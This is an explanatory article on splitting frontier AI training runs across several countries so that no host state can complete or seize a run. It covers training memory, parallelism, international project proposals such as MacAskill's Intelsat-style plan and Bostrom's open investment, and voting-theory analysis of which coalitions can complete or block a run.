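# Splitting AI training clusters across countries so that no single state can complete or seize a run

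## How a large training run works and what a host state controls

Splitting an AI training cluster across countries means placing the computers for one training run in several states, so that no state can finish the run alone or keep the resulting model for itself. The idea comes up in discussions of joint AI projects among governments. If one state hosts all of a project's hardware, it can cut the power, send in the police or pass a law, and its partners abroad can do little to stop it at the time. Advocates of a split hope to remove that advantage by spreading the hardware, or the model itself, across several countries.

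A site is a data centre, or group of data centres, in one country that takes part in a shared run. Its host state is the state whose territory it is on. Under split custody, several countries physically hold the chips or the model of a single run. How much this protects the partners depends on what each site holds during training and who can access it.

### The training step

A large language model is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The program that arranges the operations is short and, for many models, public. The weights are found through training, which is the expensive part.

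Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, each of which takes the output of the one before as its input, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. A single number, the loss, measures how far those probabilities were from the text that actually followed. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The resulting list, with one entry per weight, is the gradient. The update then moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With w for a weight, g for its entry in the gradient and η for the step size, the plainest rule is

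w ← w − η·g

Large runs generally use a refinement such as Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves the weight by roughly η·m/√v. A weight moves steadily if its gradient keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping. These averages make up the optimizer state, which anyone who continues training the model will want, though it isn't needed to run the finished model.

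This describes pre-training, the first and usually the longest phase. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and a program scores them before each update. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the ratio of forward to backward passes in this phase as high as 1000 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in pre-training.

### What there is to copy

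With Adam and the common mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, training needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more exact master copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. This usual count goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) restates it. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes (TB) while it trains. The 16-bit weights alone take up 2 TB, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive.

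*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the 16 bytes per weight to 7 without loss of quality, or to 5 if the program releases gradient memory as it goes. The same trillion weights would then need 7 or 5 TB. A figure for the size of "the training state" therefore means little without the number formats and optimizer behind it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. Developers save one at intervals because hardware fails. It can omit the gradient, since the next step computes a new one; *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on training with lower-precision numbers, also treats the master weights and optimizer states as persistent and the gradient as temporary. Under the 16-byte convention, the persistent data takes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for the trillion-weight model, and the methods of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues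 cut checkpoint size by more than half. Someone who has the weights but not the optimizer state can use the model immediately. They can also train it further, though the optimizer's averages take some steps to build up again.

Analysts measure the size of a whole run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Chips differ in how many they perform per second, so analysts convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

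### Two ways of sharing the work

No single chip can hold a trillion-weight model in training, let alone train it in a reasonable time. Such a model takes up 16 TB of memory before it processes any text, and an H100 has 80 GB, so holding it takes at least 200 H100s. Large runs combine two basic ways of dividing the work, and what a host state would find in the building depends on which one the developers use between sites.

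In data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own share of the text. Each group runs its forward and backward pass, the groups average their gradients, and all of them apply the same update, so the replicas are identical again when the next step begins. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an almost N-fold speed-up for N groups under ideal conditions. Communication between the groups reduces this speed-up. In an illustration by Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange takes another second, so a fifth of the time is spent on communication. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a gradient as the number of weights times the bytes per value, which is 2 TB for a trillion weights at 16 bits. Sites have to exchange gradients after every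 step unless they use a method such as DiLoCo, which lets them train separately for many steps between exchanges.

The run needs a synchroniser to collect the updates from the sites, merge them and send the result back. In the simplest design the synchroniser is one server, but in faster designs the replicas pass pieces of the gradient among themselves.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the text, so each group of chips holds only a few consecutive layers. *OptPipe* (2025) gives an example with 32 layers on four chips, where the first chip holds layers 1 to 8, the second 9 to 16, and so on. The first stage processes the text and passes its intermediate results to the next, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way. *ETH* (2026), a paper on clusters of mixed hardware, describes how engineers cut each batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another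 to keep the later stages from standing idle. The messages between stages differ from those in data parallelism. By the formula of Avesani and colleagues, their size depends on the batch, the length of the text and the width of the layers, not on the total number of weights. But each stage must wait for its input, so a slow link delays every stage after it.

Engineers can also split single layers among chips, which is called tensor parallelism. The chips must then exchange data constantly and in sync, so engineers prefer to keep this method among chips with very fast links to one another.

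Real runs nest these methods. For the first Gemini models, according to notes on multicluster training by Lockwood, Google grouped 4,096 of its own TPU chips into a "superpod", put one replica of the model on each superpod, and used data parallelism across superpods in different data centres. A thief with access to one superpod would have found the whole model there. If Google had instead split the pipeline across buildings, each building would have held only some of the model's layers, which are no use without the rest. However, losing one building would have stopped training until engineers loaded its layers elsewhere from a checkpoint. Weights divided this way, so that no site holds the whole model, are called partitioned weights.

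### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies already routinely train models in several places at once. Kryś and colleagues name Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, although neither Google nor OpenAI has published the distances between sites. Companies spread out training because of the electricity it needs. The largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts by 2025 and were projected to reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to find at a single point on the grid. Lockwood reports that Microsoft advertises a wide-area network of up to 400 terabits that connects its data centres in different regions for one job.

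Kryś and colleagues distinguish such runs from volunteer projects on the open internet, though policy writers often discuss the two together. They call training distributed when a central entity coordinates several physically distant pools of computing power, and decentralised when it draws on pools and contributions from a community without a central coordinator. They sort runs by the number of locations and the number of contributing parties. Grok 3 had one of each, GPT-4.5 had many locations and one party, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. INTELLECT-1 is a model of about 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect and its contributors trained across continents. Kryś and colleagues concede that no project had yet become fully decentralised, since projects usually still rely on a server to merge the updates or an organisation to hand out the tasks.

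A run shared by several governments does not fit neatly into this scheme. Like INTELLECT-1, it would have many locations and contributing parties, but it would also have a coordinator, an agreed schedule and a closed list of members. The coordinator matters more here than the number of parties. When a run has an agreed schedule and known sites, there is someone to negotiate with and a place to send inspectors. Such a run counts as distributed training under the wording of the definitions.

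### Owner, operator, host and holder

People speak of "China's data centres" or "American compute" as if one party stood behind each building. At least four relations can come apart:

- owning the site, meaning the buildings or the chips (which may themselves have different owners);
- operating it, meaning running the machines and controlling the administrator accounts;
- hosting it, meaning having it on one's territory;
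- holding a usable copy of the model, meaning all the weights in readable form, with the code to run them and enough chips to do so.

A cloud region on the Indonesian island of Batam illustrates this. Indonesia is the host state, but a Singaporean company, DayOne, owns the data centres, and an American company, Oracle, runs the computers in them. Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025) described a deal in which Oracle leases the data centres from DayOne as sole tenant. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), an entry in the research organisation's directory compiled from satellite images and company statements, lists Oracle as the owner, which presumably refers to the chips.

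The fourth party is the customer. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a five-year agreement that gives Tencent, the Chinese technology group, access to roughly 100,000 AI accelerators in Oracle data centres across Southeast Asia. If such a customer trained a model at a site arranged like Batam, the weights would belong to a Chinese company and sit in the memory of an American company's chips, in a Singaporean building in Indonesia.

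Companies already use chips hosted in other countries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud company named Aolani. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. That may be true, but ByteDance could still keep every model it trains there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* reports that Firmus, an Australian company, has signed a contract to supply OpenAI with capacity from two Malaysian data centres.

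*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common foreign operators are, using data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects. Weighted by investment, the American share was 48%, and 56% among projects with reported AI uses. These numbers are rough because the paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, data collection stopped in 2024, and over half of the projects had no identifiable operator. Still, a government that hosts the largest data centre in its region may well find that the people who control access to its systems report to a head office abroad.

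International law lets more than one state claim authority over such a site. The host can base its claim on territory, and the operator's home state can base its claim on the company's nationality. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The host state can enforce its claim more easily because its police can reach the gates, power lines, cables and most of the staff, and its seizure laws may give it further powers. It can stop a site within minutes. Putting the site to use is harder because that requires the operator's credentials or people who can replace them. To obtain a usable copy of the model, the complete weights must also be in the building, and whoever goes in must be able to read them.

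### The five-country example

In a hypothetical case, five countries, A to E, jointly train a trillion-parameter model under one coordinator. The run takes about 10^27 operations and uses 300,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Country A has half of the chips and the other four have one eighth each.

Each H100-equivalent does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so 300,000 of them do 1.2×10^20. Over a hundred days, or 8.64×10^6 seconds, that comes to 1.04×10^27 operations, or about 10^27. The rate per chip assumes that the run achieves about 40% of the hardware's theoretical peak. Epoch AI's capacity figures imply a peak of roughly 2×10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent with 8-bit numbers, and hence about 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. Any large run loses much of that to waiting and communication.

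| | Country A | Each of B, C, D and E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 150,000 | 37,500 | 300,000 |
| Operations contributed in 100 days | about 5×10^26 | about 1.3×10^26 | about 10^27 |
| Weights on site if every site has a replica | 2 TB | 2 TB | five full copies |
| Weights on site if layers follow the share of chips | 1 TB | 0.25 TB | one full copy |

The weights are at 16 bits, and the full training state is 16 TB per replica on the older convention. A site that keeps a complete checkpoint stores about 12 TB, made up of the master weights and the optimizer state. It can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit working copy, which is a rounded copy of the master weights.

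None of these quantities is large by 2026 standards. The first two buildings at Batam, at an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents, 33 megawatts and $1.3 billion, would slightly exceed country B's share. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts a single campus in Malaysia at 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the whole example uses, and lists the owner of its chips as unknown. The five countries could therefore put the whole run in one place and avoid many of the difficulties of long-distance links, but they divide it because they do not trust any one host with all of it.

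The lower half of the table shows an awkward choice. With replicas, B hosts only an eighth of the chips but has the whole model within its borders, in the same 2 TB as A. With the layers divided, B has only an eighth of the model, but the other four cannot complete a step without B's site until they have loaded its layers somewhere else.

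## Proposals to spread frontier training over several countries

Most real proposals for spreading frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day, come from concern about electricity, money and dependence on American companies. Spreading the sites is meant to make a large project easier to build or to agree on. Distrust of the host, the motive in the five-country example, plays little part. However, two philosophers, Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, propose measures against a host state that seizes a project, and both have the United States in mind.

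### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets out the most explicit plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and do it more cheaply. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's member states held shares, and their voting power was based largely on how much they had invested.

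Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the semiconductor industry depends on suppliers based there. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan in the hope of making China more willing to join later. Other countries and companies could buy shares, but only countries would vote. One or more existing AI companies would build the models under contract. Member states would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 operations, the size of the run in the five-country example.

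The plan divides the chips, the weights and the decisions by different rules. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. Every data centre would have a kill switch that could disable its chips remotely, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to it. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the voting shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later investors could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing the values it is trained to follow would need two thirds of the votes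 and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research behind the plan, argues that other countries get most of the benefit from real influence over a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to join if it can run the project from day to day.

MacAskill proposes both the kill switches and the encryption because the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He fears that a single country in control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could become a world dictatorship. Yet he places half of the chips in the United States, partly because electricity there is cheap and the grid is easier to expand, but mainly because he thinks the country would refuse to join otherwise. The state he most wants to restrain is therefore also the largest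 host, in the position of country A. Spreading the data centres over several countries does little by itself to restrain such a host, so the plan depends heavily on the switches and the encryption, and on whether a switch still works after a government has seized the building.

He doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote he describes a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. The Dutch prime minister might be able to shut down a data centre in Texas under the main proposal, but under the variant the Netherlands could destroy only the chips it owned. If the United States owned half of the total, it would keep that half.

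Another footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the encryption. This is a method of dividing a secret number among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. For nine founders and a threshold of six, a computer would pick random coefficients for a polynomial of degree five,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where s is the secret and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Six points determine the polynomial and hence s, while five points fit every possible value of s equally well. Each share is as long as the secret, so in practice the project would divide a short decryption key in this way and not the 2 TB of weights. MacAskill does not specify whether the founders hold parts of the key, parts of the encrypted file or both. If they divide only the key, every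 site can store the whole encrypted file and no single loss destroys it. If they divide the file as well, one founder could perhaps make the model unusable by deleting its part. He also adds the condition "if technically feasible". That is a large condition, because chips that train or run a model normally need its weights in readable form.

The note ends with a draft treaty in plain English that omits much of this protection. The draft still places half of the computing power in the United States and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so one other state could host all of the second half. It drops the requirement that the founders consent to major decisions, so two thirds of the votes would be enough. It also mentions neither kill switches nor divided weights, so the signatories would have no technical means of enforcing the division of chips and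 votes.

MacAskill calls the note "work-in-progress" from a line of research that he does not plan to pursue, and he expects to be wrong about many specifics. He has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems will speed up AI research only moderately, and that commercial incentives will be enough to make companies build systems that do what their makers intend.

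One reader objected in an online comment that the voting rule would amount to a permanent dictatorship by the Five Eyes, and that China, Europe and South America would have no reason to accept it. The reader gave the Five Eyes' share of the votes as 67%, but that is the combined share of all nine founders. The objection still holds, because countries outside the founding group could never outvote it. MacAskill concedes that this group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only arrangement the United States would join. He also says that more participants could make it harder to keep the project's information secure, which bears directly on custody.

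### Spreading ownership

Bostrom (2025) argues for a different safeguard in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He would leave AGI to one or more companies, probably American, and let people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies for safety but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.

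Bostrom argues that influential shareholders, such as senators, pension funds and wealthy families, would have personal reasons to oppose the confiscation of an AGI company. Mining and oil companies already protect themselves this way in countries with weak courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Foreign governments with shares would receive profits and votes, so they would have somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. Bostrom also expects property law to hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose, and to be available much sooner than a treaty.

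He compares this with an Intelsat for AGI, which MacAskill and Rose Hadshar had proposed in 2025. He argues that private owners would give the partners more confidence that the host will leave the project's assets alone when the stakes rise, and that governments would not have to provide all the money. He grants that a government-run project might look more legitimate, and that foreign states might keep more of the profits if these did not first pass through the American tax system.

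Stock ownership is very unequal. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. This is a fair reply to supporters of a national project but a weaker one to MacAskill, whose plan sets aside shares for countries that put no money in.

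The protection also depends on how much a government will care about investors when AGI is at stake. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to nationalisation than arms manufacturers, since they could earn enormous profits while employing few people. So besides relying on shares, he would place a significant portion of the data centres in other countries, as far as security allows, and he suggests that the company could also keep assets such as the weights abroad. A government might not attempt a seizure if it knew it could not capture everything.

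Spreading training over several countries protects chips from seizure better than it protects weights. If half of the data centres are abroad, a government that confiscates the ones at home gets half as many chips. Keeping a copy of the weights abroad would stop Washington from cutting its partners off from the model, but Washington would still have the model as long as another copy stayed in the United States.

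Bostrom also describes a kill switch, in more detail than MacAskill does. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send periodic signed messages to the American data centres. The chips keep running only while at least N of these messages arrive. With nine key-holders and N set at four, at least six countries would have to stay silent to halt the chips. This has two advantages over an ordinary off switch. A government that cuts the cable to block a foreign command would also cut off the messages its chips need, and no foreign country can stop the project by itself. MacAskill leaves open whether one founder could act alone. If one could, every founder would have a veto over the whole project, and a single stolen key could shut it down.

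Bostrom also says that if the United States broke its side of the bargain, states with data centres on their territory could seize them as a last resort. He counts this as a check on the US government. But a host could also seize a site for a bad reason, and the more countries host a project, the more of them have that option.

### Pooling chips to reach the frontier

Other proposals are motivated by countries' fear of being shut out of frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", its term for countries with considerable talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several people who work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They warn that a bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models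 may lose access to them, have its data copied or face worse terms of trade, while one that avoids those models may fall behind economically and militarily.

The proposed remedy is a joint project along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would share the costs, the governance and the right to use the models. The hardware would be only partly spread out, in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, on the grounds that researchers work better when enough of them are in one place and that chips still perform slightly better when concentrated. Data centres in different countries could train models together where practical.

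Abecassis and colleagues want the project to minimize its use of computing power located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, since a provider could cut off access or tamper with the models. They do not raise the same concern about members. A state that hosted one of the few core facilities would have considerable power over the other members, and the blueprint contains no safeguard against that state seizing the facility.

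*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes the case for spreading training more thoroughly, across many European data centres. Negele also worked on the blueprint. The report argues that this might ease bottlenecks in power, politics and chip supply. Utilities commit more readily to several smaller sites than to a single site that draws several gigawatts, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Politically, more member states would get a share of the investment, and countries outside the EU could join more easily. The report acknowledges that distributed training creates no new chips, but it can combine clusters that are each too small for frontier work.

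The capacity figures in the two publications show that the shortage is severe. The last column gives the time each region would need for the five-country run, which takes 30 million chip-days (300,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days). These times assume that each region uses all its chips and loses nothing to slow links.

| Region and date | H100-equivalents | Days for the five-country run |
|---|---|---|
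| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 28 |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 130 |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 380 |
| United States, start of 2026 | about 1.4 million | 21 |
| Europe, start of 2026 | about 123,000 | 244 |
| United States, 2030 | at least 19.4 million | under 2 |
| Europe, 2030 | about 3.2 million | 9 |

Abecassis and colleagues took the October figures from Epoch AI, and the others come from Andersson Lipcsey and Negele. The two sets cover different groups of countries and may use different counting methods, so the rise in the American figure within a few months is not a reliable growth rate. The European figure for 2030 also includes sites that are likely, but not certain, to be built. Even so, at the start of 2026 all of Europe would have needed eight months for a run that the United States could have finished in three weeks. By 2030 Europe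 could have ample capacity for a run of this size, but frontier runs will be larger by then and the United States would still have six times Europe's capacity.

European companies have begun to organise along these lines. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes AI Gigafactory Northern, a group that wants to link existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries for frontier training. Its founders include the network company Nokia, the cloud company Nscale and the Swedish telecoms operator Telia. They responded to a July 2026 call from EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. The call is meant partly to reduce reliance on American technology. The members call their federated model "resilient, cross-border" but do not connect this with the possibility that Finland or Estonia might seize a site. A federation could also give each site its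 own jobs instead of dividing a single run, in which case there would be no shared model in training for a host to seize.

Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed in September 2026 that the BRICS+ countries, a group of large emerging economies, pool computing power and build shared foundation models, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *Two sides to China's open AI proposal*. He also proposed joint training programmes, though these may be for people rather than models. The shared models would be open, so once developers published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run them and a host state would gain nothing by seizing a copy. It could still seize the chips, or take an unfinished model before publication. The editorial objects that models developed under Chinese jurisdiction must conform to the state's objectives, whoever runs them later.

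### A project for the middle powers

In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and later lifted the order. The analyst Anton Leicht responded with a proposal, *The Moonshot* (2026), in which he asks what middle powers, meaning sizeable countries other than the United States and China, would need to build a frontier model of their own.

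He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely members, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. More than half of this would go on at least 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and on data centres that draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot. If they are roughly right, the project alone would need at least as much computing power as Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect in all of Europe by 2030, since a Blackwell chip is faster than its predecessor, the H100.

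Leicht proposes spreading the data centres over several host countries, mostly to get them running quickly. Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia have renewable power, and France and Finland have nuclear power. Some treasuries would also insist on investment at home, and some governments would insist on having their own secure data centre.

He takes the risk of members defecting more seriously than the other advocates of pooling do. The United States could offer a member large investments and an exemption from export controls to leave. He proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, and that those who leave early lose their stake. He also proposes a "coercion shield" against American pressure on the whole coalition. If Washington blocked chip sales, the members would withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need.

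Both measures make it expensive to leave the project, but neither prevents a member from keeping what is inside its borders. A government can pay money into a common fund that its successors cannot reach, but a data centre in Finland remains under Finland's physical control even if a previous government promised it to the coalition. Leicht's penalties would not stop a member that valued the chips and the model more than its shares.

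None of the pooling plans, from the Oxford blueprint to Leicht's, is presented as protecting the partners from a member that seizes the site on its own soil. They are mainly a defence against the US and Chinese governments and foreign companies. A government that joined one for protection against its fellow members would have to add that protection itself.

### Buying access instead

Leicht does not recommend that governments start his project now. He thinks their best chance is still to negotiate access to American models, backed by investments and supplies that make the United States depend on them in turn. He thinks the project is worth its expense only if frontier models become decisive for economic and military power and the United States proves too unreliable a supplier. He rejects the cheaper compromise of a national company that follows a few months behind, because it could not see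 what to copy if Washington restricted access to the best models, and importing them would cost less if it did not.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It sorts possible futures by how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. It finds that controlling something the AI industry cannot do without is useful in nearly all of these futures. In the most dangerous one, with fast progress and a wide gap, such control may be some countries' best chance of keeping their access.

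The disagreement with Abecassis and colleagues is mostly about how far a supplier can be trusted. Both sides can cite June 2026, when foreign users lost the best models overnight and then got them back. Access deals are cheaper, and a country can conclude one long before a joint project has trained anything. But the customer holds neither the chips nor the weights, and has no fallback if the supplier's government withdraws access. Building data centres at home would not clearly solve this either. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) treats the benefits that advocates promise from European data centres as dependent on open questions.

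Access may also require loyalty to one bloc. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since declared that trusted partners in Pax Silica cannot also take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. Some governments want to avoid this choice by forming their own coalitions. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together. Twenty countries and the EU had already issued a joint statement calling for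 controls on frontier models, but it does not include a plan for a shared training run.

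## The power to complete a run and the power to block it

Partners who split a training run may want to prevent any country from finishing it alone, and they may also want every country to be able to stop it. MacAskill's Forethought note includes encrypted weights for the first aim and kill switches for the second. An arrangement can achieve one aim and fail completely at the other, and voting theory has exact terms for the difference.

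### Completing and blocking coalitions

Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954) studied games in which every coalition of players either wins outright or can do nothing. *Mathematical Structures of Simple Voting Games* (Machover and Terrington, 2013) uses the definition from Taylor and Zwicker's *Simple Games*, the standard book on the subject. A game consists of a finite set N of players and a list of winning coalitions. Any coalition that contains a winning coalition also wins. A coalition blocks if the players outside it form a losing coalition.

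For a training run, the players are the sites, and winning means finishing by a stated deadline. A completing coalition is a set of sites that can finish the run by the deadline without the others. A blocking coalition is a set of sites whose withdrawal prevents the others from finishing in time. Adding sites to a completing coalition leaves it able to complete the run, because the extra sites can stand idle.

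It follows that a set of sites S can block a run exactly when the remaining sites cannot complete it. If S withdraws and the remaining sites can complete the run, it finishes on time and S has not blocked it. If they cannot complete it, no smaller group among them can either, so S has blocked it. By the same argument, S can complete the run exactly when the remaining sites cannot block it.

This relationship is called duality, and it means that either list of coalitions determines the other. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) mentions blocking coalitions as an alternative way to describe a whole game. Governments that agree on who can finish a run have therefore also settled who can stop it, even if they never discuss it. Machover and Terrington also prove that duality reverses order, so making a run harder to finish also makes it easier to stop. If the partners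 change the arrangement so that some group can no longer complete a run, everyone outside that group gains the joint power to block it.

*The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a coalition is blocking only if it cannot win by itself. Under the definition used here, a coalition can have both the power to complete a run and the power to block it, as all five sites together do.

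### Rules that count sites

Under the simplest rule, any k of n sites can complete a run. If b sites withdraw, the remaining n − b sites cannot complete it when n − b is less than k. Blocking a run therefore takes at least n − k + 1 sites.

If a run needs k of its n sites to finish, at least n − k + 1 sites must withdraw to stop it. Preventing any site from completing the run alone requires only that k be at least 2, while allowing any single site to halt it requires that k equal n. With two sites, these conditions are the same. With nine sites and k = 2, no site can finish alone, but eight must withdraw to stop the run.

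*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which introduced the method MacAskill suggests for the encrypted weights, describes the same problem. Shamir warned that if a group needs everyone's consent to act, any member can paralyse it with a veto. His method splits a secret into n shares, any k of which can recover it. A suitable choice of k and n lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block.

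In the five-country example, three values of k give very different arrangements:

| k | Sites needed to complete | Sites needed to block | Coalitions that can complete | Coalitions that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 31 |

The last two columns always add up to 32, the number of subsets of five sites, because a set of sites can block a run exactly when the remaining sites cannot complete it.

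If any two of the five countries can finish the run (k = 2), one host alone can neither complete it nor block it. A and B could finish against the wishes of the other three, and C and D could finish a rival version at the same time. With k = 3, however the five countries divide into two sides, exactly one side can finish. Valentiner and Volić call this a constant-sum game. Shamir favoured the same proportion, n = 2k − 1, for splitting a key into n pieces, because the owner can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while a thief who finds k − 1 of the remaining pieces learns nothing about it. With k = 5, any one government can stop the run, and so can a long power failure at any one site.

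Under MacAskill's rule for the weights, any six of the nine founders can decrypt them (n = 9, k = 6), so any four can block decryption. The United States therefore needs three partners to block it, and six other founders could decrypt the weights without American consent.

His voting rule for major decisions gives a different result because it requires two thirds of the votes as well as six of the nine founders. Machover and Terrington show that under such a combined rule, a coalition must meet both conditions to win but can block by defeating either one. With 52% of the votes, the United States can block alone, since everyone else together has 48%. Any four founders can also block, even with only 7 or 8% of the votes, because only five founders would remain. Washington could therefore veto the release of a model while six other founders held enough parts of the key to decrypt it. And if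 any founder could use the kill switches alone, running the chips would require the consent of all nine, while decrypting the weights would require only six.

### Completing by a deadline

For chips, a count of sites is rarely the right rule. If every site has a replica, each can continue alone and eventually finish. Country B, with one eighth of the chips, would need 800 days for the whole run, so the claim that B cannot complete it is true only if it means "by the deadline".

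Deadlines matter partly because a run that starts later can use better hardware and algorithms and so overtake a longer one, as Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 months. Its central estimate is that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, by the time B finished its 800 days, others could train an equally good model with about one eleventh of the operations. But the nine-month limit is economic, and a government that wanted the model for its armed forces and had no other way to get one might accept a longer wait.

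A coalition with a fraction s of the chips takes 100/s days, if it loses nothing to slow links. It can complete within T days when s is at least 100/T. Valentiner and Volić call this kind of rule a weighted game: each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its weights add up to a quota. In eighths of the total, A has a weight of 4 and the others have 1 each. The quota falls as the deadline moves back:

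| Deadline | Chips needed | Smallest coalitions that can complete | Smallest coalitions that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 100% | all five | any one country |
| 120 days | 83% | A and three others | A alone; any two others |
| 150 days | 67% | A and two others | A alone; any three others |
| 200 days | 50% | A alone; the other four together | A and one other |
| 270 days | 37% | A alone; any three others | A and two others |

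The number of countries in a group is a misleading measure of its power to complete the run. Of the five countries, A, B and C together would need 133 days, while C, D and E would need 267. A promise that no two countries can finish the run gives little assurance if one of them holds half the chips, because that country may be able to finish it alone.

A also has one of the two powers at every deadline in the table. If the deadline is under 200 days, A can block the run alone, because the others have only half the chips and cannot finish in time. If the deadline is 200 days or longer, A can complete the run alone. A host with slightly more than half the chips can have both powers at once. With 52%, it could finish alone in about 193 days, while the others would need 208, so at any deadline in between it could both complete the run and block the others.

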